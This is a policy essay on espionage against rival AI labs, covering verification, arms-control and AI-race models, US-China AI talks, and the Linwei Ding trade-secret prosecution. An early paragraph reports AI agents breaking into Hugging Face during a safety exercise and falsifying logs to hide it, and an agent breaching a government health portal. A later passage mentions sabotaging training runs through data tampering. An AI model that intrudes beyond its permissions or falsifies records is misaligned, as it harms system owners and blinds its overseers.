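# Espionage against rival AI labs: what it can replace and how it could escalate

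## How a state can learn about a rival's AI program

Espionage against AI laboratories is the secret collection of information about how another country's developers build, test and use advanced AI systems. Governments care most about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A small number of companies, mostly in the United States and China, build nearly all of these models. To train one, a company processes an enormous amount of data on many thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. This produces a set of learned numbers called the model weights, and anyone who copies them can run the model. The information a foreign government would most like to see is therefore largely stored on private companies' servers or known to the people who work there.

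Besides spying, a government can learn about a rival's AI program by asking, reading what the companies publish, or observing from a distance. Official US policy, set out in the AI Action Plan of July 2025, recommends that agencies monitor "foreign frontier AI projects that may have national security implications". The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, welcomed the recommendation and called it critical.

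### What governments want to know, and what they assume without it

Most obviously, a state will want to know what its rival's best models can do, including any the rival has not released. A model that finds software flaws faster than people can, or that helps design a pathogen, changes a defence ministry's plans even if the public never sees it. The rival's computing power comes next, because a developer's stock of chips limits how large a model it can train and how many copies it can run at once. Training plans are also useful, because a government that knows when the next large training run will start, and at what scale, has some months to prepare for the result.

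Safety failures matter to a rival because the damage can cross borders. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* describes two recent cases. Nearly 700 autonomous agents running on OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and tried to hide the break-in by falsifying logs, and Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. China and the United States therefore have the same reason to want early word of an AI accident in the other country.

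Military use is harder to identify, since the same model can draft a logistics plan or a press release. In VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* ("SI", for super intelligence, is the Trump administration's name for AI), Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council describes the Chinese military's efforts to use AI to speed up its decisions and act faster than an adversary. An outsider cannot tell from the model alone how far those efforts have progressed.

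A government that knows little about a rival's AI program still has to plan, and the usual worry is that it will plan for the worst. The papers in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection on the race to build AI that matches people across most tasks, disagree about how much of the danger comes from ignorance. Sarah Kreps, a political scientist, starts from Robert Jervis's account of the security dilemma, in which steps one state takes for its own safety make another less safe. When one state adds to its capabilities, its rival cannot tell whether the addition is for defence or attack, assumes attack, and adds to its own. The first state then draws the same conclusion about its rival. At some point waiting seems to mean facing a stronger enemy later, and striking early can start to look rational. Kreps thinks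 AI makes this worse because progress lies in datasets, proprietary code and private computing clusters, which a rival cannot count as it can count missiles. She compares this to the period from 1945 to 1962, when Washington and Moscow were deeply uncertain about each other and went through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba.

Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, instead sees the danger in the speed of the race, which tempts companies and governments to cut corners on safety and security. Reliable information should calm things down if Kreps is right, but if Brundage is right, it may simply show a government that its fears were justified. He warns that a state that believes a rival is close to neutralising its deterrent may feel it has to strike first. Better information lowers the danger when the truth is less alarming than what the government had assumed, and nobody can know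 beforehand that it will be.

Guesses about a rival can also be too low. Oliver Guest of IAPS points out that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, seemed to catch many American policymakers completely off guard, although some open sources had commented on its importance months earlier. Someone in government who read those sources and whom others believed could have prevented that surprise without any spying.

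### From asking to breaking in

The ways a state can learn about a rival's AI program differ in how far the rival consents to them. Cooperative access is information the rival agrees to give, through inspections, data exchanges, official talks or joint testing. If the terms are broad enough, a government can ask questions and check the answers against what it sees. But the rival chooses what to show, and may prefer to show nothing. Kreps describes a prisoner's dilemma in which a state that opens up while the other stays closed may end up at a disadvantage, so each has a reason to wait.

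A state can learn about a rival's AI program from the research and models that developers choose to make public. Companies publish research papers, test results and technical reports. Some, including DeepSeek, also release model weights, so a foreign laboratory can run and probe the models on its own machines. In the United States, that work falls partly to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body whose tasks include research into Chinese models, according to IAPS.

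Published material leaves out whatever a company keeps to itself, which may well be its best model, and the developer decides what a published number covers. DeepSeek's technical report put the cost of training its V3 model at about $5.6 million. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) rejects the figure as misleading, on the ground that it omits the true cost of data that DeepSeek acquired by distillation. Distillation means copying a model's abilities by querying its public interface and training on the answers. It differs from the activities described here because it needs no spy inside the lab. The agencies serve a government that competes with DeepSeek, so their account of its motives deserves some caution. But their narrower complaint is fair, because a reader who took $5.6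 million for the whole cost of building V3 would have misjudged the program.

A state can observe a rival's data centres remotely without the rival's consent, but only from the outside. A data centre that can train a frontier model is a large building with heavy power and cooling equipment, and satellites can photograph it. Kreps suggests that compute tracking and energy-use signatures could verify development activity without intrusive inspection. This is in slight tension with her remark that AI lacks visible indicators, but they can both be true. An observer may see a data centre being built and infer from its power draw that it is running, without knowing whether the chips inside are training a new model or answering customers' questions.

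A human source is a person whom the rival has given access to secret information and who passes it to an outside party without the rival's permission. "Insider" is a different category that covers any employee or contractor who misuses authorised access, whether or not a state directs them. The best-known insider at an AI developer is Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer whom US prosecutors charged with taking the company's AI trade secrets.

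Finally, network intrusion is unauthorised entry into a computer system for any purpose. The intruder acts without the rival's consent, can work from another continent and, if the entry succeeds, can read what the laboratory's staff read.

### Espionage, theft and sabotage

An intruder can use access to a laboratory for several purposes, however they got in. One is espionage, which means gathering information that its owner keeps secret. For example, an intruder who reads a laboratory's training schedule learns when to expect its next model without disrupting the laboratory's work.

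Theft means taking something the thief can use, and copying model weights is the clearest case. The developer still has its model, but the thief now has it too, without having paid to train it. How useful the model is to the thief depends on how much computing power they have, which Brundage expects to be the main limit on what other states can do with frontier models they steal.

Sabotage damages or alters a rival's AI program. A saboteur who corrupts a training run, for example by tampering with the data, may leave the developer with a model that fails outright or one that misbehaves in ways nobody notices for months.

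Espionage and theft overlap, because cyber espionage normally means any network intrusion that observes or copies information, whether that is a lab's schedule or its model weights. An intrusion becomes cyber sabotage when the intruder damages, degrades or alters a system or its data. Shaun Ee of IAPS, writing about the Chinese cyber threat to American AI, treats sabotage as a worse harm than theft.

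### Official contact between the United States and China

Cooperative access between the United States and China has always been limited, so worsening relations would not take much of it away. Official talks on AI began in Geneva on 14 May 2024 and resulted from a meeting between Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping in San Francisco the year before (Keaten and Chan, 2024, *In first AI dialogue, US cites 'misuse' of AI by China*). According to Watson (2024), in *Statement by NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks on AI*, the United States sent officials from the White House, the State Department and the Commerce Department, while China sent officials from its foreign, science and industry ministries, the economic planning commission, the internet regulator and the Communist Party's central foreign affairs office. Watson lists no one from a defence ministry or a company that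 trains models.

American and Chinese officials met behind closed doors in Geneva. By the American account, they had "candid and constructive" discussions about AI safety and risk management. The Americans also complained about "the misuse of AI" by China and others, and the Chinese about American "restrictions and pressure". China-US Focus' *China and the United States Begin Official AI Dialogue* (2024) records no concrete decisions, deliverables or joint statement, and adds that nobody had expected any. Geopolitechs, a newsletter that covered China's account of the meeting, saw very limited consensus and no material outcome. A week after the meeting, RSIS (2024), a Singapore school of international studies, warned that the two governments could not keep AI talks separate from the rest of their relationship.

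In November 2024 Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, but this statement of principle gave neither side a view of the other's systems. In September 2026 the two governments held AI talks during a round of trade consultations, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese report, names Vice-Premier He Lifeng and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as the leaders, who were clearly more senior than those at Geneva. It also calls these talks the first AI dialogue between the two countries, which suggests that little of the 2024 effort had survived. Days later Donald Trump and Xi met in Washington, and the White House announced a continuing dialogue and a channel for AI incidents, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue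 amid AI tensions*. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) note in *Before the first AI crisis* that the summit itself ended without a formal AI agreement.

The November contacts did not go much further. Bessent said beforehand that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before release, according to Reuters' *US, China must stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation, rivalry* (2026). That would have some value, but a country can explain how it tests its models without disclosing the results. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) included one sentence on AI, about guarding against safety risks and keeping the technology under human control. Bessent later said that the presidents had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions.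 VOA reported that no written statement from the talks includes this agreement, and according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official quoted by VOA, thinks the September results may already be close to the most the relationship can accommodate.

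None of this lets either government see inside the other's labs. No public agreement gives any state the right to inspect another state's AI labs, and there is no public record of a state ever having that right. The closest arrangement is voluntary and between allies. Britain's AI Security Institute has tested unreleased American models by agreement with the companies that make them.

Nuclear arms control went much further, and Kreps thinks this is partly because inspectors can see and count missiles, whereas a developer can copy code, conceal it or disclose only selected parts. In the same collection, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe point to a political obstacle. Civilian and military AI are often functionally identical, so inspectors would need access to a state's economic secrets as well as its military ones. That makes inspection a much larger concession than it was for missiles.

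### The narrowing of informal contact

The two countries' researchers learned much of what they know about each other directly rather than through a government, by studying at each other's universities, meeting at conferences, writing papers together and using each other's products.

Both governments have restricted this. Trump's Proclamation 10043 of May 2020 suspended entry for Chinese graduate students and researchers with ties to institutions that support China's "military-civil fusion" strategy, its policy of using civilian technology for military purposes. In early 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid travel to the United States. When the two governments renewed their 1979 science and technology agreement in December 2024, they limited it to basic research and excluded critical and emerging technologies,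 a category in which the US government includes AI.

Trade in services has narrowed as well. American AI companies restrict access to their models by region, although the NSA, CISA and FBI describe a gray market of proxies, known as "transfer stations", that Chinese developers use to get around the limits. A supplier learns very little about a customer who hides behind a proxy, whereas open commerce used to give each side information about the other.

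Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that on 16 November 2026, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department issued rules restricting remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, over the objections of China's foreign and commerce ministries. TechRadar explains that the rules target Chinese organisations' renting of capacity in overseas data centres. They probably reduce what Washington can learn about China's AI program. A company that rents out computing power knows roughly how much each customer uses, and a chip seller knows how many chips it has shipped. Bessent says that China has ordered few of Nvidia's H200s, the most advanced processor its buyers can get under licence, because it is trying to build its own supply. A Chinese developer that trains on Chinese chips in a Chinese data centre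 leaves no such records abroad.

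## Whether spying can replace agreed access

Whether espionage can substitute for agreed access depends on what a government wants the information for. A defence ministry that only wants to plan can use a stolen training schedule as well as one the rival hands over. But information also helps two governments keep a bargain in which each holds back because it can see that the other is doing the same. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025), which covers how the US government might run a project to build human-level AI, proposes that one team track adversaries' progress and another develop ways to verify international agreements. Spying can do a fair amount of the tracking, but it is a much weaker way to keep a bargain.

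### Five points of comparison

Agreed access covers only what the agreement names. An inspector can ask for a training log and have an engineer explain it, but can't enter a building the agreement leaves out. A spy may reach that building, and may also hear what managers intend to do next, which a company is unlikely to volunteer. But a spy sees only what their job or network access allows, and no agency can count on having a source in the right place. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) gives the example of Iraq, which hid most of its biological weapons program for years after the 1991 Gulf War. Outsiders found out only because Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected after a family dispute.

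Spying is closer to agreed inspection in reliability than it looks. Inspectors can measure things themselves and come back to check, while a human source often passes on hearsay and may exaggerate to please the people who pay them. But an intruder who copies a laboratory's internal test results has the same numbers as its managers, and the laboratory didn't produce them to impress outsiders.

A rival can deceive both inspectors and spies. It can tidy up a site before inspectors arrive because it knows when they are coming and what they will look at. It can't do this for a spy it doesn't know about, but if it discovers the spy, it can leave them in place and feed them false documents, which the spy's government may trust for years.

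A spy's report can change a government's own plans, but it is of little use for accusing a rival, whereas inspectors' findings are meant to be shared. A government that publishes what a spy told it helps the rival work out who the spy is. Coe and Vaynman connect this to what Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson call the disclosure dilemma, in which a state that reveals evidence of cheating may lose its ability to detect the next case. The rival can also deny the charge, and an ally who has not seen the spy's material has to take it on trust.

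Espionage does worst at reassuring the lab being watched. A lab that grants a rival access knows what the rival has seen and can expect it to worry less. A lab that is unaware of a spy cannot count on this, and one that discovers a spy will probably be alarmed.

### What a single report is worth

A calculation with invented numbers illustrates how much a spy's reliability matters. Suppose a government thinks there is a 20% chance that a rival is near a breakthrough. Its spy reports a breakthrough 80% of the time when there is one and 30% of the time when there isn't. In 1,000 such situations, the spy would report 160 of the 200 real breakthroughs and raise 240 false alarms in the other 800 cases. Of the 400 reports, 160 would be right, so a report from this spy should raise the government's estimate from 20% to 40%.

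Now suppose an inspection detects 95% of real breakthroughs and raises a false alarm 5% of the time. It would produce 190 correct alarms and 40 false ones, so a positive finding should raise the estimate to about 83%. The lower false-alarm rate accounts for most of the difference between this and the 40% estimate. An estimate of 40% justifies collecting more information, but it is weak grounds for drastic action. This is a problem for proposals such as Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), under which states would threaten to sabotage each other's bids for AI dominance and so would need to detect those bids reliably.

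More spies can close the gap. If three such spies independently report a breakthrough, the estimate also reaches about 83%. Their independence matters because three spies who have read the same planted memo provide no more evidence than one.

The inspection's advantage also depends on its coverage. If the agreement lets inspectors into only half of the places where the rival might be working, they would detect about half of real breakthroughs. A clean inspection would then lower the estimated chance of a breakthrough from 20% to only about 12%, while an all-clear from the spy would lower it to about 7%. A government with such narrow access might reasonably put more trust in its spy, at least when the spy reports no breakthrough.

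### Agreements that spying can verify

Coe and Vaynman, both political scientists, argue that states rarely agree to limit their arms, even when an agreement would save both sides money, partly because inspectors may learn how to attack the state they inspect. Someone who checks that a military base holds no banned weapons also learns the base's layout. Coe and Vaynman find the usual explanation, that each state fears the other will cheat in secret, incomplete because a state that wants to prove its compliance can let the other side inspect. A workable agreement must therefore reveal enough to catch cheating, but not so much that the monitoring state would do better to break the agreement and exploit what it has learned. Sometimes no level of access meets both conditions, so the states keep arming.

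Their model has one state that may arm and another that watches it, though they find similar results when both may arm. In each period the watcher makes an offer or takes some costly step, such as building up its own forces or attacking. The other state decides whether to admit monitors and whether to arm in secret. If it admits nobody, the watcher has to rely on spies, intercepted communications and overhead images. Coe and Vaynman call an agreement on these terms a closed deal, and it is the case in which espionage really does replace agreed access. A closed deal can hold only if

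δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(W − V) − k

The left side is what the arming state risks by cheating. S is the value the two states would jointly lose if the deal collapsed, λ is the chance that a secret effort succeeds within one period, and τ is the chance that the watcher detects an effort that has not yet succeeded. The right side is the temptation to cheat. W is what the state could expect from a conflict once it had armed, V is what it would get if the watcher caught and punished it, k is the cost of trying, and δ discounts the future.

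Suppose that W − V is five times S, and ignore k. If a secret effort has a 10% chance of succeeding in each period, the watcher must be able to detect an unfinished effort about 44% of the time. If the chance is 20%, the watcher must detect every unfinished effort. Spying that is good enough against one rival can therefore fail against another that is twice as fast.

Between the world wars, the Washington and London naval treaties limited large warships without any inspections. Espionage was enough because shipyards needed years to build such a ship and usually did so in the open. The British Admiralty thought inspections were clearly unnecessary for checking the number of ships or the size of their guns. The same powers failed to agree on limits for air and land forces. A factory that made civilian aircraft could quickly switch to bombers, and spies could not easily tell the two industries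 apart. Inspectors could have helped, but Britain refused to admit them, partly because they would have discovered how low its stocks of war material had fallen.

Cold War arms control followed a similar pattern. Satellites could watch missiles in fixed silos, and Coe and Vaynman credit them with making the first strategic arms agreement, SALT I, possible. The later treaty on intermediate-range missiles covered mobile launchers, which could move unseen at night, so it needed inspectors. American negotiators made inspections tolerable by devising a sensor that would recognise banned missiles leaving a factory but would not reveal the design of permitted ones. Researchers have proposed similar technical checks for AI.

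AI development partly resembles the battleships and partly the aircraft factories, because a large data centre is easy to see from outside but the work inside it is not. Satellites and spies might therefore be able to verify a limit on the number of large data centres, but verifying a limit on what developers train in them would probably require some form of access. Coe and Vaynman similarly say that warships should be easier to limit in a closed deal than cyber weapons.

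The model assumes that a state can improve its espionage without making its rival easier to attack. That is reasonable for a spy who counts hulls from the dockside, but much less so for an intruder in a laboratory's network, who may learn the laboratory's defences along with its training schedule. Such an intruder creates the same danger that makes states refuse inspectors, and no agreement limits where the intruder can look.

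Spying can also ruin the access that a state has already granted. According to Coe and Vaynman, the CIA penetrated the inspection teams in Iraq and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. Saddam obstructed inspections of his palaces and of the office that handled his personal security, and senior American officials took this as a sign that he was hiding weapons. Iraq had in fact suspended its programs by 1996. American intelligence nonetheless concluded in 2002, almost entirely by presumption, that they were continuing, since a skilled concealer would leave little evidence. Finding nothing cannot reassure a government that expects a guilty rival to hide the evidence. Coe and Vaynman even say that the 2003 war would have been avoided if inspections had not threatened Saddam's security. That puts a lot of weight on one cause, but fuller inspections would plausibly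 have corrected the mistake.

### Whether knowing a rival's progress makes a race safer

Even accurate information could do harm if it makes the rivals race harder. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) sets out a simple model of this. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI then causes a disaster with probability one minus the team's safety level. When μ is large, capability affects who wins more than skimping on safety does. The model also includes a level of enmity between teams. At 0, a team does not mind who succeeds, and at 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

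For two teams, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Enmity 1, μ = 2 | Enmity 0.5, μ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, including its own | 0% | 50% |
| Its own capability only | 33% | 78% |
| Both capabilities | 42% | 67% |

The model is safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own, but a government cannot make its own developers forget how good they are. Espionage can show a team its rival's capability in addition to its own. With enmity at its maximum and skill fairly important, this raises the danger from 33% to 42%. With less enmity and more to gain from cutting corners, it lowers the danger from 78% to 67%. When both capabilities are known, the leader sets its safety level according to the size of its lead, taking more care the further ahead it is.

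Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, keep most of this model, but in their version two states compete and the one with the higher score can lose through luck. They call the importance of a small lead "decisiveness" (m). If m is 6, a state that is 0.1 ahead wins about 65% of the time, and as m grows the leader's victory becomes certain. They find that the race is usually safer when the states know each other's capabilities, except when decisiveness is high. In the example they plot, with enmity at 0.9, this exception begins at about m = 6. They mention espionage so effective that nobody can keep a secret as one way capabilities could become known to all.

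They expect decisiveness to be high when a technology is an iteration of an existing one, because developers then know how effort turns into success. Frontier AI arguably fits that description, since much of its progress has come from enlarging and refining existing methods. If so, better spying could make an AI race more dangerous. I would be wary of relying on this, though, because both models assume that the two sides are equally well informed. Spying often informs only one side, and the other does not know what its rival has learned.

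Teams in these models also choose only once, so they cannot react to what they learn. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) instead lets two firms adjust their speed at every moment. Safety research advances at a fixed rate, and whenever the best model is ahead of it, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. If the risk is high enough, the firms can keep each other to a safe pace without outside enforcement, because each would respond if the other sped up. This restraint is harder to sustain when a firm can hide its internal models before releasing them, because it can build a larger lead before its rival reacts and so gains more by speeding up. Good spying would let the rival react sooner. Fudenberg and Koh write about companies, but think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China.

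The models' results are more compatible than they seem. Knowledge of a close rival is dangerous if a state can only respond by racing, but it is useful if both sides can slow down together and monitor each other's slowdown.

Emery-Xu and colleagues expect a state that knows it is far behind to compete less. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports evidence of the opposite. Pairs of participants raced under identical rules, and falling behind led them to develop less safely. But the participants risked only a setback to themselves, and a government might behave differently if the disaster would hit everyone.

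### The missile gap and RYAN

During the Cold War, spying helped correct one dangerous mistake and contributed to another. In October 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were producing missiles like sausages. The US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union was far ahead and could have hundreds of long-range missiles as early as 1959. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that this belief pushed the United States into a hurried build-up. By 1961, when the United States learned of its error, it had 40 such missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Photographs from Corona, the first American spy satellite program, which began returning film in August 1960, did much to correct the estimate.

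This gives limited support to the case for watching a rival without its consent. Satellites could settle the question because missile sites, unlike AI models, are visible from above. The build-up also continued after the correction, and by 1965 the United States had more than 1,000 of these missiles.

The Soviet Union's own attempt at early warning went badly. In 1981 the KGB and Soviet military intelligence began Operation RYAN, whose name abbreviates the Russian for "nuclear missile attack". Moscow told its officers abroad to look for signs that the West was preparing a surprise nuclear strike, such as lights on late at night in government ministries or unusual activity at blood banks. Much of what the public knows about the operation comes from Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain. By his account, many officers did not believe an attack was coming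 but reported the signs anyway because headquarters had asked for them, and headquarters then took the reports as confirmation.

In terms of the earlier calculation, RYAN's false-alarm rate had climbed towards its hit rate. When the two are equal, a report should not change anyone's estimate, yet Moscow appears to have grown more worried as the reports came in. In November 1983 NATO held an exercise, Able Archer 83, that rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons. Historians still disagree about how seriously Soviet leaders feared that it was cover for a real attack. Gordievsky, himself a spy, told London how nervous Moscow had become, and London passed the warning on to Washington. These years therefore give good reason to use human sources and to avoid a system that rewards them for bad news.

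### DeepSeek and the American collection plan

DeepSeek apparently surprised the intelligence agencies too. It released its R1 model in January 2025, on the day of Donald Trump's inauguration, and Mark Warner, vice-chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, said the intelligence community had been "caught off guard", according to Mint Mumbai's *How spy agencies are experimenting with the newest AI models* (2025).

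The public signs went back further than the few months that IAPS mentions. *Lessons for U.S. Intelligence from the 'DeepSeek Surprise'*, an opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, points out that Chinese media were already publishing glowing profiles of DeepSeek in 2023, the year it was founded. The profiles described its pursuit of human-level AI and its large new office. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, had written about DeepSeek's capabilities several times. Analysts of Chinese industrial policy also had a reason to watch Hangzhou, where DeepSeek is based, because the city offered AI developers up to 250 million yuan (about $34 million) a year towards computing costs.

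Some of these signs look stronger in hindsight than they would have at the time. Many startups get a flattering profile and a big office, and superiors would soon have stopped listening to an analyst who raised the alarm about each one. SemiAnalysis's articles were better evidence. The Cipher Brief also cites reports that some Pentagon employees were using DeepSeek's chatbot by the autumn of 2024, but concedes that what the agencies knew is largely classified. Analysts may have missed the company's importance, or their warning may never have reached the officials who later said they were surprised. In either case, the government had trouble noticing or passing on information that was already available, and it might well have overlooked a stolen document too.

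In July 2025, the AI Action Plan recommended that agencies "prioritize, collect, and distribute" intelligence on foreign frontier AI projects, according to AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), an archive copy of the text. The plan assigns this work to the intelligence agencies, the Energy Department, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the National Security Council and the White House science office. The recommendation appears in a part of the plan about adopting AI, next to one asking defence and intelligence officials to keep comparing how far American and foreign security agencies have adopted AI tools.

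The call to distribute intelligence is the part of the recommendation that most directly addresses the DeepSeek surprise. Involving the Center for AI Standards and Innovation should also help, since its staff already study Chinese models. The Cipher Brief goes further and proposes making it easier for intelligence analysts to talk to American companies, which they can currently do only after clearing what it calls onerous bureaucratic hurdles. The recommendation itself does not specify how agencies should collect the intelligence, so they could follow it by reading Chinese technical papers, recruiting an engineer at a Chinese laboratory or breaking into the laboratory's network.

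## Human sources and the Linwei Ding case

Recruiting an engineer at a rival laboratory comes closer to agreed access than most kinds of spying do, because a source on the staff can explain what a document means and answer follow-up questions. But people also take secrets out of AI companies to get rich or to land a better job, and an outsider may struggle to tell whether someone is spying for a rival or acting for personal gain. The prosecution of Linwei Ding depended largely on that question.

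### Agents, volunteers and people who change jobs

A recruited agent is someone an intelligence officer has selected, cultivated and persuaded to pass on secrets. The officer can direct the agent to find answers to a government's specific questions. Xu Yanjun, an officer of China's Ministry of State Security, tried to recruit an engineer at GE Aviation. He arranged for the engineer to give a paid talk at a Chinese university and then asked for technical details of jet engines. An American court sentenced Xu to 20 years in prison in 2022.

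A volunteer approaches a foreign service without prompting. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, walked into the Soviet embassy in Washington in 1985 and offered secrets for money. A volunteer can bring excellent material, but the service has to wonder whether its rival sent the volunteer.

Some insiders steal for a private venture. Anthony Levandowski took confidential files on self-driving cars from Google, with no foreign state involved, according to the Justice Department's *Former Uber Executive Sentenced To 18 Months In Jail*. If the venture is in another country, that country's government may benefit from the theft, but it didn't choose what the insider took.

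Finally, employees who change jobs take what they have learned with them, which is usually legal if they leave the documents behind. Peter Kisang Kim, an engineer at the chip company Broadcom, took documents with him and consulted Broadcom's trade secrets while working for a startup based in China, according to the Justice Department's *Former Broadcom Engineer Sentenced To Eight Months In Prison*.

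Chinese talent programs blur these distinctions. They offer salaries, research funds or laboratory space to people who bring knowledge from abroad. An applicant is offering to help a state, even though an intelligence officer may never have approached them and the research may be lawful.

### What Ding took

Google hired Ding in 2019 to work on the software that runs its AI data centres. According to the Justice Department's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), he copied text from internal documents into the Notes application on his company laptop, converted the notes to PDF files and uploaded them to a personal account. This helped him avoid immediate detection. He did this from 21 May 2022 until 2 May 2023.

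The indictment sorts the trade secrets into seven categories. Four cover the design of Google's AI computers and the software that manages them. These computers use either Google's own chips, Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), or graphics processors bought from another company. A fifth category covers the inner workings of the TPU, and the last two cover a network card that moves data quickly between machines. Together, the trade secrets describe how to make thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. None covers model weights, which labs fear losing to network intruders.

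Published figures for the size of the theft vary widely, partly because they count different things. The first indictment, in March 2024, mentioned more than 500 files, and the second, in February 2025, more than 1,000. Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case* gives the government's eventual total as 1,255 documents, or about 14,000 pages. Prosecutors claimed that only 105 of these were trade secrets, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). Those 105 documents apparently came to 2,425 pages, the figure that the news magazine The Wire China gives for pages alleged to contain trade secrets. The "more than two thousand pages" in many reports therefore refers to about a sixth of what he uploaded.

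### Rongshu and Zhisuan

Ding had been in touch with a job recruiter in China since 2020. The Wire China, drawing on messages shown at the trial, reports that the recruiter introduced him to six companies without much success. One turned him down because he lacked experience with graphics processors. In the spring of 2022 the recruiter put him in touch with Yuan Ye, chairman of Beijing Rongshu Lianzhi Technology, a startup backed by the payments company Ant Group. Ding spoke to Yuan in May and made his first upload, of 129 files, the same month. In June Rongshu offered him the post of chief technology officer at 100,000 yuan (about $14,800) a month.

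That August, Yuan asked Ding to tell Rongshu's engineers about Google's internal document library and whether any confidentiality rules applied. Ding replied that the rules covered the documents but not what former employees knew. He was roughly right about the law, but he still worked for Google and had already uploaded hundreds of its documents.

Ding spent the winter in China. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, he and Yuan planned to buy many Nvidia chips and build a supercomputer that could train a language model. They sought $5 million to $8 million from investors, but several well-known firms turned them down. One wanted more detail on how the system would work. Ding had thousands of pages of such detail in his personal account, so his failure to satisfy the investor gives some support to his later defence that he never used the files.

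He left Rongshu in April 2023 and founded a company, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology. In May he applied to MiraclePlus, a Chinese startup program. Prosecutors alleged that he sent it a video in which he presented Google's technology as his own, and that he set up an email account in the name of a Google vice-president so that he could provide his own reference. MiraclePlus accepted him. At its investor conference in Beijing that November, he promised in his slides to "replicate and upgrade" Google's computing platform.

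Most of Ding's dealings with Chinese state bodies took place that autumn. Lingang Group, a state-owned company in Shanghai, discussed investing 10 million yuan, and he met officials at a government-backed industrial zone in Chongqing. His list of prospective customers included a state-owned supercomputer maker and a think tank under the industry ministry. In December he prepared an application to a Shanghai talent program, in which he said his product would help China reach the international level in computing infrastructure.

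Google's security staff noticed in early December that Ding had uploaded another 66 files. An investigator called him on 8 December, when he was in China, and Ding signed a statement that he had deleted any confidential material. The investigator closed the case. Three weeks later, Google learned about the Beijing presentation, searched Ding's activity records and found the earlier uploads. Security footage showed that a colleague had been scanning Ding's badge to make it look as though Ding was in the office. The FBI searched Ding's home on 6 January 2024, the day before he was due to fly to Beijing on a one-way ticket.

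### Two crimes with one act in common

Prosecutors charged Ding with two crimes for each of the seven categories of trade secrets, under different sections of Title 18 of the US Code.

| | Theft of trade secrets (section 1832) | Economic espionage (section 1831) |
|---|---|---|
| What the defendant does | Knowingly steals, copies or receives a trade secret without authorisation | The same |
| Who must stand to benefit | Anyone other than the owner, economically | A foreign government, instrumentality or agent, in any way |
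| State of mind about that benefit | Intent | Intent or knowledge |
| Harm to the owner | Defendant intends or knows that the theft will harm the owner | Not required |
| Link to commerce | The secret relates to a product or service in interstate or foreign commerce | Not required |
| Maximum penalty per count | 10 years and $250,000 | 15 years and $5 million |
| Outcome for Ding | Convictions upheld on all seven counts | Acquitted on all seven counts, for lack of proof that he intended or knew of a benefit to the Chinese government |

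A person can commit economic espionage without any contact with a foreign government. Ding asked the court to dismiss those charges, arguing that no government had sponsored the theft and that he had disclosed nothing. Judge Vince Chhabria refused, holding that the law required neither sponsorship nor disclosure, according to Courthouse News' *Ex-Google employee must face charges of stealing AI secrets* (2025). He added that the benefit to a foreign government could be strategic or reputational as well as economic. But he already thought it "dubious" that Ding had meant to help China rather than use an opportunity it offered. He let the charges go to trial because of a company memo about selling services to public universities and city governments.

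At trial, Ding's lawyers argued that the documents weren't secrets because more than 160,000 Google employees and contractors could open many of them. They also said he had never used, sold or passed on any of the documents. On 29 January 2026, after three hours of deliberation, the jury convicted him on all 14 counts.

Chhabria upheld the theft convictions in June, finding "overwhelming evidence" that Ding had meant to benefit himself and Zhisuan, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026). The problem with the espionage counts was timing. Prosecutors had told the jury that the theft took place between May 2022 and April 2023, but their evidence of plans to work with state bodies came from the following September onwards. They replied that a jury could infer that he had intended to work with the state from the start. They also argued that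 his download of the files to his own computer in December 2023 was part of the same crime. Chhabria thought the theft had been complete by April, and noted that prosecutors had never presented the download to the jury as a theft in itself.

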